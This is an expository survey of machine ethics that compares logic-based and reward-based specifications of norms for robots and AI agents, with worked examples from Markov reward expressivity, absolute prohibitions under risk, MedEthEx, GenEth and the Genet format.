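This proposal includes a small C program that compares actions, along with worked examples, but no model has been trained or tested. It acknowledges that verifying the internal workings of an arbitrary language model is unrealistic with current techniques, and that the program's guarantee depends on whatever converts a real situation into labels such as "endangers human life".

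The examples also reveal problems with the ranking. An action either violates a property or does not, so endangering one person counts the same as endangering a thousand. If endangering the one person involves a lie and endangering the thousand does not, and the actions are otherwise equal, the program chooses to endanger the thousand. And because non-discrimination is a hard rule and protection of life is not, the program would let someone die rather than use a discriminatory criterion. A designer who noticed these features could change both.

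### Principles that a model learns from

Companies already specify conduct during training, mostly in ordinary language. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written a constitution that explains the values it wants Claude to have and why. Anthropic treats this document as the final authority over all other training and instructions. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) reports that an earlier version relied more on explicit principles and guardrails than on judgement about the situation.

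A constitution can cover the bakery email without defining "about", because the model interprets the text, but no program can derive what follows from it. Anthropic wants its narrower guidelines, on subjects such as medical advice, never to conflict with the constitution. A solver could search two sets of formulas for a conflict, but a person or a model has to read two English texts and judge whether they conflict. Designers can read and change the document, which was the test for explicit ethics drawn from Moor, but a model already trained on it does not change until they retrain it or give it the new text.

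Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared kinds of training material in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training on cases that closely resembled a test of misconduct improved results on that test but not on separate audits. Documents about Claude's constitution, stories about AI systems behaving admirably, and conversations in which Claude advises someone on an ethical dilemma all improved conduct in situations very different from the training material. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient, and teaching the model to explain why one action was better than another helped more.

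This suggests a risk for Formal Raising. If formal properties only label a narrow set of cases as right or wrong, the model may learn little beyond those cases. Drechsler and Plump's suggestion to train on explanations as well as verdicts therefore looks more promising, but nobody has tested it.

The experiment did not compare English principles with formal ones, so it doesn't show that formal rules train models badly. Elkoussy and Perez's *AgentLTL* (2026) offers some evidence that formal rules can work. They scored a small model's runs against temporal-logic rules, such as rules on the order and number of its tool calls, and used the score as part of the reward. On two kinds of procedure not included in training, the model's compliance score rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and its correct answers from 7.7 to 46.2 percent. But the tasks used artificial arithmetic tools, and half of the reward came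 from correct answers and similarity to a reference run, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement.

Monitors are still necessary despite this finding, because better training lowers the probability that the accounting agent sends Lee's data without consent but doesn't prove that it never will. A monitor that labels the email correctly blocks it regardless of how the model was trained. Elkoussy and Perez found that blocking calls with a warning improved compliance in five of seven models but slightly reduced it in the other two, which already complied well.

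## What logic and numbers can each express, prove and compute

The agent may send Lee's tax return only if Lee has consented and has not since withdrawn consent, so the rule depends on the past. Temporal logic has an operator for this. A standard reward function has no equivalent, because it assigns a number to each transition regardless of what happened earlier. Researchers call such a reward Markovian, after the assumption behind MDPs.

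### A task that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent through Markov rewards. In the simplest version, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward captures the task if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. They proved that some tasks have no such reward. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do.

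A smaller example needs only two streets. The delivery robot travels along one and then the other, and on each it can keep left or keep right. Either side is acceptable, but people have to be able to predict where it will go, so it must use the same side on both. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for left and right on street 1, and l₂ and r₂ those on street 2, after discounting. The four policies have these values:

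- left, then left: l₁ + l₂
- right, then right: r₁ + r₂
- left, then right: l₁ + r₂
- right, then left: r₁ + l₂

The values of the two consistent policies add up to l₁ + l₂ + r₁ + r₂, and so do the values of the two inconsistent ones. If each consistent policy had a higher value than each inconsistent one, the first sum would be larger than the second, so no choice of the four numbers works. Temporal logic can express the task in one short formula, G(left) ∨ G(right). Some norms of equal treatment have the same structure. For example, a hospital may let its robot serve patients by order of arrival or by urgency, but not switch between the two from ward to ward.

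Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward function could express some of the 200 sets, and these failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The experiment shows that failures aren't confined to unusual cases, but it doesn't show how often a designer would meet one, because designers don't choose tasks at random.

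### When memory repairs the reward

The two-street task becomes easy if the state includes the side the robot used on street 1. The designer can then deduct a point for changing sides, which gives consistent policies a value of 0 and inconsistent ones a lower value.

A reward machine adds such memory systematically. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines it as a finite-state machine that reads labels describing what has just happened, moves between its own states and gives out rewards. The agent chooses its action based on both the environment's state and the machine's. The delivery robot needs three machine states: "no side yet", "left" and "right". According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine holds enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markovian again. *DeepDFA* (2026) uses the same pairing of states for tasks written in temporal logic, so a designer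 can write a norm as a formula and still train the agent with ordinary rewards.

This works when the verdict on a run depends on a limited number of facts about what has happened in it. It doesn't help when the verdict depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arise. Abel and colleagues give an example of two policies that differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that no Markov reward can give one of them a higher value than the other. A robot that would push a bystander aside in some situation it never meets therefore scores the same as one that wouldn't, although a virtue ethicist would care about the difference. Linear temporal logic has the same limitation, because its formulas are true or false of runs that occur. With either formalism, the designer can get round the problem by adding the situation as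 a possible starting state.

Several rewards can sometimes replace memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some list of Markov rewards. In the two-street example, ignoring discounting, one reward could give +1 for keeping right on street 1 and −1 for keeping right on street 2, and another could reverse the signs. Consistent policies score 0 on both rewards, while each inconsistent policy scores −1 on one of them, so the designer can require both totals to be at least 0. But a robot that tosses a coin on each street changes sides half the time, and its expected score is also 0 on both.

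### Priorities, caution and possibilities

In Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' civility game, a large enough weight made every optimal policy ethical. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) seems to contradict this result. It proves that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Outside trivial cases, this rules out both lexicographic priority and maximising one reward while keeping another above a minimum.

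Both results are correct. The weight guarantees only that the best policies are ethical, whereas Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. Suppose the robot at the kerb can also dawdle, which loses 15 seconds, while waiting loses 10, and that avoiding fast crossings has strict priority over saving time. Always dawdling is then better than crossing fast once in a thousand times and waiting otherwise. But with a weight of 1,000 seconds on each fast crossing, the average penalty is 15 for always dawdling and 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 10 = 10.99 for the other policy, so the reward ranks them in the wrong order. A weight of 1,000,000 corrects this ranking but still ranks always dawdling below crossing fast once in a million times and waiting otherwise.

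Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking of policies because learners in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so the reward has to help them choose between imperfect ones. This is a good reason to care about the ranking for agents that learn with neural networks, but it matters much less for a small MDP that a computer solves exactly.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates a theorem that a Markov reward can represent preferences between policies if and only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms of standard expected-utility theory and a fifth axiom about time. One of the four, continuity, requires that for any three options ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If the options are a punctual delivery, a late delivery and a collision, someone who gives avoiding collisions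 strict priority prefers the late delivery to every gamble that includes a collision, however unlikely. This violates continuity, so no Markov reward can represent that person's preferences.

Caution about risk causes a similar problem. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent prefers a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model such caution by applying a curve, such as a logarithm, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward has totals equal to these curved totals on every possible run. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on what the agent has already gained or lost, so the state needs to include a running total. Similarly, if waking a patient for the third time in a night is worse than waking them the first time, a hospital robot's state needs to include a count of wakings.

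Other norms concern what could happen. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which a robot can obey without ever returning. For one known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the rest, but no single reward function does this for every environment. Computation tree logic, which describes the possible futures branching from each state, can express such an instruction directly, but linear temporal logic can't. Translating a norm into numbers takes a lot of work even in one field. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires that a car always be able to stop behind the one in front, and its designers had to fix the response times and braking limits before they could express this requirement as a distance.

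Neither family can express everything the other can. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and proved that linear temporal logic and reward machines can each express tasks that the other can't. The formula "the robot eventually returns the purse" is equally true whether the robot takes a day or a year, whereas discounting makes returning it later worth less. A formula that is only true or false of a run also doesn't rank three violations below two. Subramani and colleagues argue that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

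### Recasting a moral theory as maximisation

Some philosophers claim that every moral theory is really a theory about maximising something. Recasting a theory in this form is called consequentialising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as constructing a ranking of outcomes so that choosing the best outcome gives the same verdicts as the original theory. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which is recast as an instruction that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

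Even if true, this claim doesn't imply that every moral theory has a reward function. A philosopher's "outcome" can include everything that led up to it, and the ranking of outcomes need not come from adding up rewards step by step. In the two-street example, we can easily rank consistent journeys above inconsistent ones, even though no Markov reward captures that preference.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, rejects the claim itself, arguing that consequentialism would have no content if every theory were a form of it. He therefore defines it precisely and shows that several sorts of theory don't fit. One of his conditions is that the ranking be the same for every agent. A robot under an absolute ban on lying must not tell one lie to stop five other robots from lying, but a shared ranking on which fewer lies are better would require the lie. Consequentialisers usually respond by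 letting each agent have its own ranking, so this part of the dispute is largely about what should be called consequentialism.

Brown also requires that there be no moral dilemmas, and no change to the ranking lets a maximiser represent one. Limarga and colleagues' Harm Avoidance forbids all 15 of the fire robot's plans when injury and damage both count as harms. In any complete ranking of the 15 plans, at least one is at least as good as every other, so a maximiser permits it. An engineer may welcome this, since the robot has to do something, but the specification no longer represents the fact that every option was wrong.

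### Absolute prohibitions and small risks

Assigning infinite disvalue to an outcome fails under uncertainty, because any chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. If waiting at the kerb carries even a tiny risk of that outcome, waiting is as bad as crossing fast, so the robot has no reason to wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* includes absolute constraints among the moral ideas that may be hard to accommodate within expected utility theory.

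Even when it is written in logic, a ban on intentionally killing innocent people needs a rule for when it is uncertain whether someone is innocent. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) describes a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose.

If the ban covers any chance of innocence, it forbids almost every use of force, just as a ban on any chance of a collision would forbid almost all driving. If it covers only certain innocence, it almost never applies. A threshold between these extremes can allow each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose shooting is forbidden when the chance of innocence is above 5 percent, and this skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, so shooting is allowed. A second skier, on another slope, threatens ten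 more people and also has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, independently of the first. Shooting the second skier is allowed too, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 percent, so shooting both is forbidden. A threshold of 10 percent would allow shooting both, but a third such skier would raise the chance to 11.5 percent, so shooting all three would be forbidden.

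In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that moral constraints protect individual people. Each skier has a claim not to be shot if the chance that he or she is innocent is too high, but the pair is not a person and has no claim of its own. So there is no reason to combine the two risks, and both shots are allowed.

This answer works well for two skiers but less well for a fleet of robots. With a threshold of 0.0015, it would allow 10,000 fast crossings a day past 10,000 different people, even though the robots would hit ten of them on average. A defender of this answer would need another reason to object to the fleet, such as the total harm. The puzzle also returns if a robot passes the same person twice, because each crossing is within the limit but together they expose that person to a risk of about 0.002, which exceeds it.

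A designer can instead apply the limit to the whole policy, as Svegliato and colleagues do with their tolerance and Makarova and Abbas do with their minimum probability of avoiding a hazard. Under a limit of 0.0015 a day, the robot may cross fast once but not twice. This is consistent because the norm never permitted each crossing regardless of the others. But someone has to choose the period, since the same daily limit allows up to a 42 percent chance of hitting someone within a year.

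Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proposes a rule of similar form, which discards the acts that do too badly in expected duty and then maximises among the rest. Barrington also discusses ignoring very small chances of wrongdoing, which lets absolutist theories give guidance under risk. But ignoring the chance each time would be a serious mistake for a machine that repeats the same act thousands of times.

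### Guarantees about the model and about the world

Both families offer proofs, and in both the proof concerns a description of the machine and its surroundings:

- A theorem prover establishes that a conclusion is true whenever the premises are.
- A model checker establishes that no run of the model violates a property.
- An exact MDP solver establishes that no other policy has a higher expected total in that MDP.
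- A constrained solver also establishes that the policy's expected penalties in that MDP are within the tolerance.

All of these proofs depend on assumptions that may be false in the real world. The crossing robot that counts a collision as 5,000 lost seconds crosses fast because its model gives a collision a probability of 0.001. If the true probability is 0.003, the expected loss is 15 seconds and the robot should have waited, even though the proof that its choice was optimal under the model contains no error. Similarly, a robot proven never to cross fast may still do so if its speed sensor reads too low.

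Some guarantees cover more possible worlds than others. The RSS guarantee covers every front car that brakes no harder than the assumed limit, whereas an MDP's policy is optimal for one set of probabilities. This is not really a difference between logic and numbers, because the designer could also prove that crossing fast is optimal for every collision probability below 0.002. Anyone who doubted the figure of 0.001 could then see that the true probability would have to be at least double that for crossing fast to stop being optimal.

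Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which city a robot will work in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even if writing one for each city would be easy. Skalse and Abate point out that a flawed simulation may understate danger, and suggest telling an agent to avoid both unsafe states and states from which it could quickly reach one. The extra margin reduces performance somewhat but leaves room for errors in the model.

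Even a guarantee about the model depends on the software that checks it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short bogus proof that the proof checker Lean accepted. For one text operation, Lean's logical definition returned an empty string while its compiled code returned the original text. Anything can be proved from such a contradiction. The flaw was outside Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs, and the bogus proof relied on an extra axiom that the compiler is correct. Anyone could see this axiom by using Lean to list the ones the proof relied on. Makers of ethical machines could publish a similar list of what their proofs assume, including assumptions about sensors and probabilities.

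### How the cost grows

A computer can solve an MDP in time that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts they record. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the surroundings give 1,048,576 states, and each further fact doubles the total. Recording ten separate yes-or-no facts about the past can multiply the number of states by 1,024. A model checker has to search the same states, so it faces the same growth.

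Logical reasoning varies more in how much computation it needs. The Pac-Man supervisor's prover took about a millisecond per move, while judging a plan by some of Lindner and colleagues' principles can be as hard as planning. The logic that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use for double effect is harder still, because it includes statements about "every" and "some" object. If a sentence doesn't follow from the premises, a prover for such a logic may search forever. Two of their conditions, that the action is not forbidden and that the agent intends no bad effect, are met only when no proof of the opposite exists. No program can confirm this in every case. In practice, the program has to stop searching at some point and assume there is no proof, so a time limit that is too short could let a forbidden action through.

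Finding the specification also takes computation. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a list of acceptable policies and either constructs a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time if rewards can take any value. If they must come from a finite set, the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. The list may also be very long, because an agent with three actions in each of 20 states has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. The formula for keeping to one side stays the same length however many streets there are, but using a short formula can still take a lot of computation, since the machine that tracks it may be exponentially larger in the worst case.

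### Cheaper proofs and disputed axioms

Formal proof used to require so much skilled work that this alone was an argument against it, but that argument is now much weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* presented a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days and which runs to 13 million lines of Lean. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output and a seventh of the length. These agents worked with the help of a list of intermediate statements and 47 results from the earlier proof.

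Agents like these could presumably check a large set of norms for contradictions, or verify the planner that applies it, at far lower cost than a few years ago. They couldn't prove which norms to adopt. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and its final statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics. According to Anthropic, humans wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. That was enough because mathematicians already agreed on what the theorem says and which axioms a proof may use. There is no such agreement on which code the hospital robots should follow. Agents could prove that code J requires R1 to end its patient's life support and that code O\* requires R1 to continue it, and Lean would accept both proofs.

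The mathematician Kevin Buzzard holds a grant to formalise the same theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only about what formalisation can now do.

Proofs that take little effort to produce can still help people who disagree about axioms, by revealing unintended consequences. Olson's formal version of Kant's test forbids honest borrowing once someone adds the fact that a single person has broken a promise to repay. Agents could test a proposed code against thousands of such facts before anyone installed it. When they find an unwelcome result, the code's supporters can change a norm, correct a factual premise or accept the conclusion, and choosing among these takes moral judgement.

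### The frameworks side by side

The frameworks also support different explanations of a decision. A prover can list the norm and facts that led to the decision. An optimiser can show how close the decision was, for example by calculating how far the collision penalty would have to fall before the robot at the kerb stopped waiting.

| Framework | How it represents behaviour | How it handles uncertainty | How it handles conflict | What it offers as an explanation |
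|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic logic with a prover (Bringsjord and colleagues) | sentences about what each agent brings about | none at first; later, graded beliefs | people choose the code; later, an adjudicator weighs reports | a proof that people can read |
| Principles applied to plans (Limarga and colleagues, HERA) | sequences of actions, or graphs of causes | mostly treats outcomes as certain | may permit no plan, or ranks the values | the condition that a plan fails |
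| Ranked or penalised violations (Dennis and colleagues, Tummala and Inclezan) | plans with a record of broken norms | treats outcomes as certain | least severe violation or lowest penalty | the norms broken, with their severity |
| Temporal logic (Maierhofer and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues) | runs that satisfy or violate a formula | fixed assumptions or thresholds | exceptions written into the formulas | the rule broken and when |
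| Rulebooks (Censi and colleagues) | outcomes with a violation score for each rule | left to the scoring functions | priority order, with some pairs unranked | the higher-priority rule that decided the comparison |
| Constrained MDP (Svegliato and colleagues) | a policy over states | known probabilities | constraint before task; may leave no policy | the constraint and its cost to the task |
| Ethical reward (Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues) | a policy over states | expected totals | a weight on the ethical reward | separate totals, if the designer keeps them |
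| Multi-Moral MDP (Kolker and colleagues) | policies and their possible histories | probabilities of histories | ranked theories, then the lowest probability of attack | the histories that count against each policy |
| Norm supervisor (Neufeld and colleagues) | a learned policy with some moves removed | forbids any move that might break a norm | defeasible rules, then the best-scoring move | a log of the norms and facts applied |

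## Generic and domain-specific implementations

These frameworks also differ in how much a designer has to rebuild when a machine moves to a new field. A constrained MDP can govern a car or a library robot once the designer specifies the states, but the safe-distance formula of RSS doesn't apply on a hospital ward. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have tried both approaches, starting with a program for any moral choice, then narrowing their work to a single medical question, and later building a general tool that produces narrow rules.

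### A patient who refuses an antibiotic

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the first program, Jeremy, which applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each action, the user enters the people it affects, how pleasant or unpleasant it will be for each of them (from 2 to −2), and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total.

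Jeremy contains nothing specific to one field, so it works in any field. But most ethicists reject its utilitarian theory because it can permit killing one person to save five. The program's coarse scale makes this problem worse. If a user enters a killing as very likely to be very unpleasant for the victim, the victim's score is −1.6. Three people who are very likely to be somewhat pleased by the killing add a total of 2.4, so Jeremy would rank it above doing nothing.

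The team then turned to Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which has no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. Their next program, MedEthEx, learns a procedure from experts' verdicts. It covers only cases in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended, and the professional must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

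Each of the two actions receives a score for three duties:

- Nonmaleficence runs from −2 (likely to cause the patient severe harm that was preventable) to +2 (likely to prevent severe harm).
- Beneficence runs from −2 (the other action would have improved the patient's life significantly) to +2 (this action will do so).
- Respect for autonomy is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is.

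A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. The team trained MedEthEx on four cases. In each cell below, the first score is for trying again and the second for accepting:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Right action |
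|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | +2, −2 | +2, −2 | −1, +2 | accept |
| 2. Relief for the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | accept |
| 3. Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, in the false belief that he has no cancer | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | try again |
| 4. Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of depression | 0, 0 | +2, −2 | −1, +1 | try again |

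### From four verdicts to a rule

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that are true of every positive example and false of every negative one. The positive examples here are the four cases, and the negative ones are the same cases with the two actions swapped. Let Δn, Δb and Δa be the first action's scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy minus those of the second action. According to the learned rule, the first action is preferable if at least one of these clauses holds:

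1. Δa ≥ 3
2. Δn ≥ −1 and Δb ≥ −3 and Δa ≥ −1
3. Δn ≥ 1 and Δa ≥ −2
4. Δb ≥ 3 and Δa ≥ −2

Subtracting the values for trying again from those for accepting the patient's refusal of the antibiotic gives −2 − 2 = −4 for nonmaleficence, −4 for beneficence, and 2 − (−1) = 3 for autonomy. Clause 1 holds, so accepting is preferable. Reversing the subtraction gives 4, 4 and −3, and no clause holds because every clause requires Δa, the autonomy difference, to be at least −2. The professional should therefore accept the refusal, although the patient will probably die.

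Now suppose the patient refuses because he does not realise how dangerous the infection is. Accepting then scores only +1 for autonomy. Trying again has differences of 4, 4 and −2, which satisfy clauses 3 and 4, so the professional should try again. Nallur describes the antibiotic case in this second form and reports the opposite verdict from the 2006 paper. The rule supports either verdict, depending on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, and a person has to judge that before the program can apply the rule.

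The scores allow 18 cases, with three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The rule gives exactly one verdict in each. Under the rule, a professional should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or the loss of a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues say this supports Ross's view that harm matters more than lost benefit. But the four training cases fit equal weighting just as well, since none of them involves slight harm without a lost benefit. The learner gave harm more weight because it selects clauses with few conditions where it can. Checking whether that weighting is right requires ethicists' verdicts on the other cases.

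The team chose logic because they found that no set of weights on the duties could reproduce the verdicts. Cases 1 and 3 prove this. Let n, b and a be positive weights for the three duties. Case 1 requires 3a > 4n + 4b. Case 3 requires 2n + 2b > 2a, so 4n + 4b > 4a. Together they imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) therefore wrongly describes MedEthEx as picking the action with the greatest weighted sum.

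However, the proof depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +7 instead of +2, weights of 1.1, 0.75 and 1 would give the right answer in all 18 cases. The logical rule still has the advantage that a doctor can read it and trace each clause to the case that produced it.

### Medication reminders and a general tool

EthEl, a later prototype, applied the method to eldercare by reminding patients to take their medication. In *Scientific American*, the Andersons describe a robot that uses an ethical principle to decide how often to remind patients. Timing matters more here than in MedEthEx, because a missed dose may do no harm for an hour but serious harm by the evening. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, treat time and probability as factors that change the scores for duties, not as duties. Under MedEthEx's rule, for example, the robot would accept a forgetful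 patient's refusal while only a slight benefit was at stake, and remind her again once harm became likely. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, report running such a system in a simulated robot and a real one.

GenEth is a general tool for deriving such rules and starts without a list of duties for any field. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and says which of two actions is better. If a feature is present in the better action, GenEth infers a duty to maximise it. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale.

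One of GenEth's domains is assisted driving, where the question is whether the car should take control from the driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should not interfere. Not interfering scores 2 more than taking control on respect for the driver's autonomy, and the two actions score the same on everything else. GenEth starts with a rule that every action is at least as good as every other, then tightens the rule until no negative example satisfies it. In this case, the tightened rule requires a difference in autonomy of at least −1.

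In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. This scores 2 more for staying in lane but 2 less for autonomy, so the first rule gives the wrong answer. GenEth adds a condition to the existing clause, that the action must not do much worse at staying in lane, and creates a second clause that any action that does better at staying in lane is preferable. After six cases, the rule has five clauses. An action is preferable if it does better than the alternative in any of these ways:

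- it keeps the car in its lane;
- it prevents a collision;
- it prevents imminent harm to people;
- it keeps to the speed limit without doing much worse at preventing harm;
- it does not do much worse on lane keeping, autonomy, speed or harm.

The last clause is a fallback that mostly favours leaving the driver in control. The first is dangerous because it has no exceptions. Suppose a driver swerves over the line to miss a child, and automatic control would have kept the car in its lane. Taking control is preferable under the first clause, but not taking control is preferable under the third. GenEth treats two actions as equally good when each is preferable to the other, so the rule ranks swerving and hitting the child equally.

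Adding a seventh case that describes the swerve would fix this, and Anderson and Anderson expect more cases to refine the rule, but someone has to think of each case first. MedEthEx's 18 cases fit on one page, whereas the five driving duties allow 18,225 combinations of differences. Many of those could never occur on a road, but six cases are not enough to identify which of the rest the rule gets wrong.

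### Five ethicists and 28 questions

Anderson and Anderson compared GenEth's rules with the judgements of five ethicists, who each answered 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 responses (88 percent), and a majority agreed with it on every question.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. About 60 percent of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, so for those questions the test measured whether other ethicists agreed with the trainer's verdicts. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 responses, or 85 percent. Each dilemma had two possible actions, so guessing would have produced about 50 percent agreement.

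The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the field where the Andersons had started. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines are unlikely to work in such a sensitive area and should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that keeping a machine from acting is itself a moral choice. It also gives up any good the machine would have done, such as the preventing of accidents that self-driving cars might achieve. The objection is strongest for machines that can't hand the decision to a person in time. MedEthEx only advises, so little is lost if it leaves hard cases to the doctor.

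### One file format for many moral theories

GenEth is generic because it can learn rules for any field. In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) tried to make their approach generic across moral theories. They argue that a machine with a single built-in theory will act against the views of many people it serves. Storing everyone's opinion on every issue would take too much space, so they designed Genet, a format that records a person's moral theory in a file of a few kilobytes.

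The format has three layers. The top layer lists what any theory must specify. The middle layer fills in most of this for a standard theory, and the bottom layer adapts it to a particular person, family or company. A file specifies:

- the agent on whose behalf the machine reasons;
- whose interests count (humans, other animals, nature or other sentient beings);
- how far drink, drugs or events such as bereavement may affect people before their requests lose moral weight;
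- whether the theory judges actions by their consequences;
- a list of principles, each of which labels something as good or bad when it affects the agent, others or both.

Rautenbach and Keet modelled utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and a Christian divine command theory, then applied them to three dilemmas. In one, Mia, an alcoholic who cannot care for herself because of an injury, is drunk and asks her care robot for another drink. If the robot applies egoism on Mia's behalf, it should refuse, because the drink harms her and she is too drunk for her request to count. Under Kantianism it should serve her, because refusing would treat her as a mere means to the robot's goal of healing her. Under the divine command theory, the Ten Commandments do not settle whether it should serve her.

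Rautenbach and Keet constructed the arguments for these verdicts themselves, because the format stores a theory but does not reason with it. Kant's first principle appears in the file as the label "universallyWillable", and another program must determine what the label applies to. Olson's formal version of the same test needed a logic of willing and several factual premises to judge one false promise. Even with the label explained, the file can support opposite conclusions. Mia's Kantian file sets her limit for intoxication at 50 percent, and in the egoist version she is 85 percent drunk. If she is equally drunk in the Kantian version, her request should carry no weight, yet the Kantian argument treats it as an exercise of her rational autonomy.

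The format also has no weights or priorities for principles. If someone can save his mother from a murderer only by lying, the commandments against lying and killing conflict, and a system that uses Genet can only report the conflict to the user. The format does not allow exceptions, because Rautenbach and Keet think one exception would lead to others until the principle was useless. They also exclude intentions and desires, so the format cannot represent the doctrine of double effect or the last of the Ten Commandments.

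These omissions show the drawback of using one format for every ethical theory. Utilitarians, Kantians and Christians can all fill in the same fields, but the format has no field for how to reason from a principle to a decision, which is much of what they disagree about.

### What researchers built and how they tested it

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work, and found 49 papers that described 48 machines in enough detail to build them. Nearly three quarters of the machines were not specific to any domain. Logical reasoning was the most common technique. Over half of the machines had been evaluated only informally or not at all.

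The survey probably undercounts domain-specific work, because its automated search required phrases such as "machine ethics" or "robot ethics", and engineers who formalise traffic rules or medical guidelines may call their work "safety" instead. General systems lack testing because they have no particular users to try them and no professional standard to meet. Some machines were also hard to classify by the theory they implemented. Two philosophers and a computer scientist still disagreed about how to classify four of the papers after several rounds of discussion.

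Reinforcement learning has since become much more common in the field, but the problem remains. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) started from 605 search results published before January 2024. They report keeping 62 papers in their introduction but 48 in their account of the selection. The lower figure is probably closer, since their tables classify about 50 different papers.

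In the papers reviewed, different teams rarely used the same test setting. Four papers used the public civility game, but all four came from the team that invented it. The most common theme was sharing resources fairly among several agents. Only two papers used moderately sophisticated simulations, one of smart electricity grids and one of financial markets. Researchers generally compared their ethical agent with an agent that had no ethics rather than with a rival ethical method.

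Such a comparison can show that a method has some effect, but not whether a supervisor, a constraint or an ethical reward works best, which is what a designer needs to know. MoralityGym now provides a common test, though only for variations on the trolley problem. Vishwanath and colleagues also question whether some of the settings involve ethics. In one, a robot chef learns to cook meals that its owner will like.

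### Four combinations

Because so many of the early systems were both general and logical, it is tempting to treat "generic" and "logic-based" as the same thing. They are independent choices:

| | Mainly logic | Mainly numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | HERA, which tests any causal graph against several moral principles | Jeremy, which adds up pleasure for any action |
| Domain-specific | a chatbot with ethical rules for customer service | METHAD, which advises on dilemmas in medical institutions |

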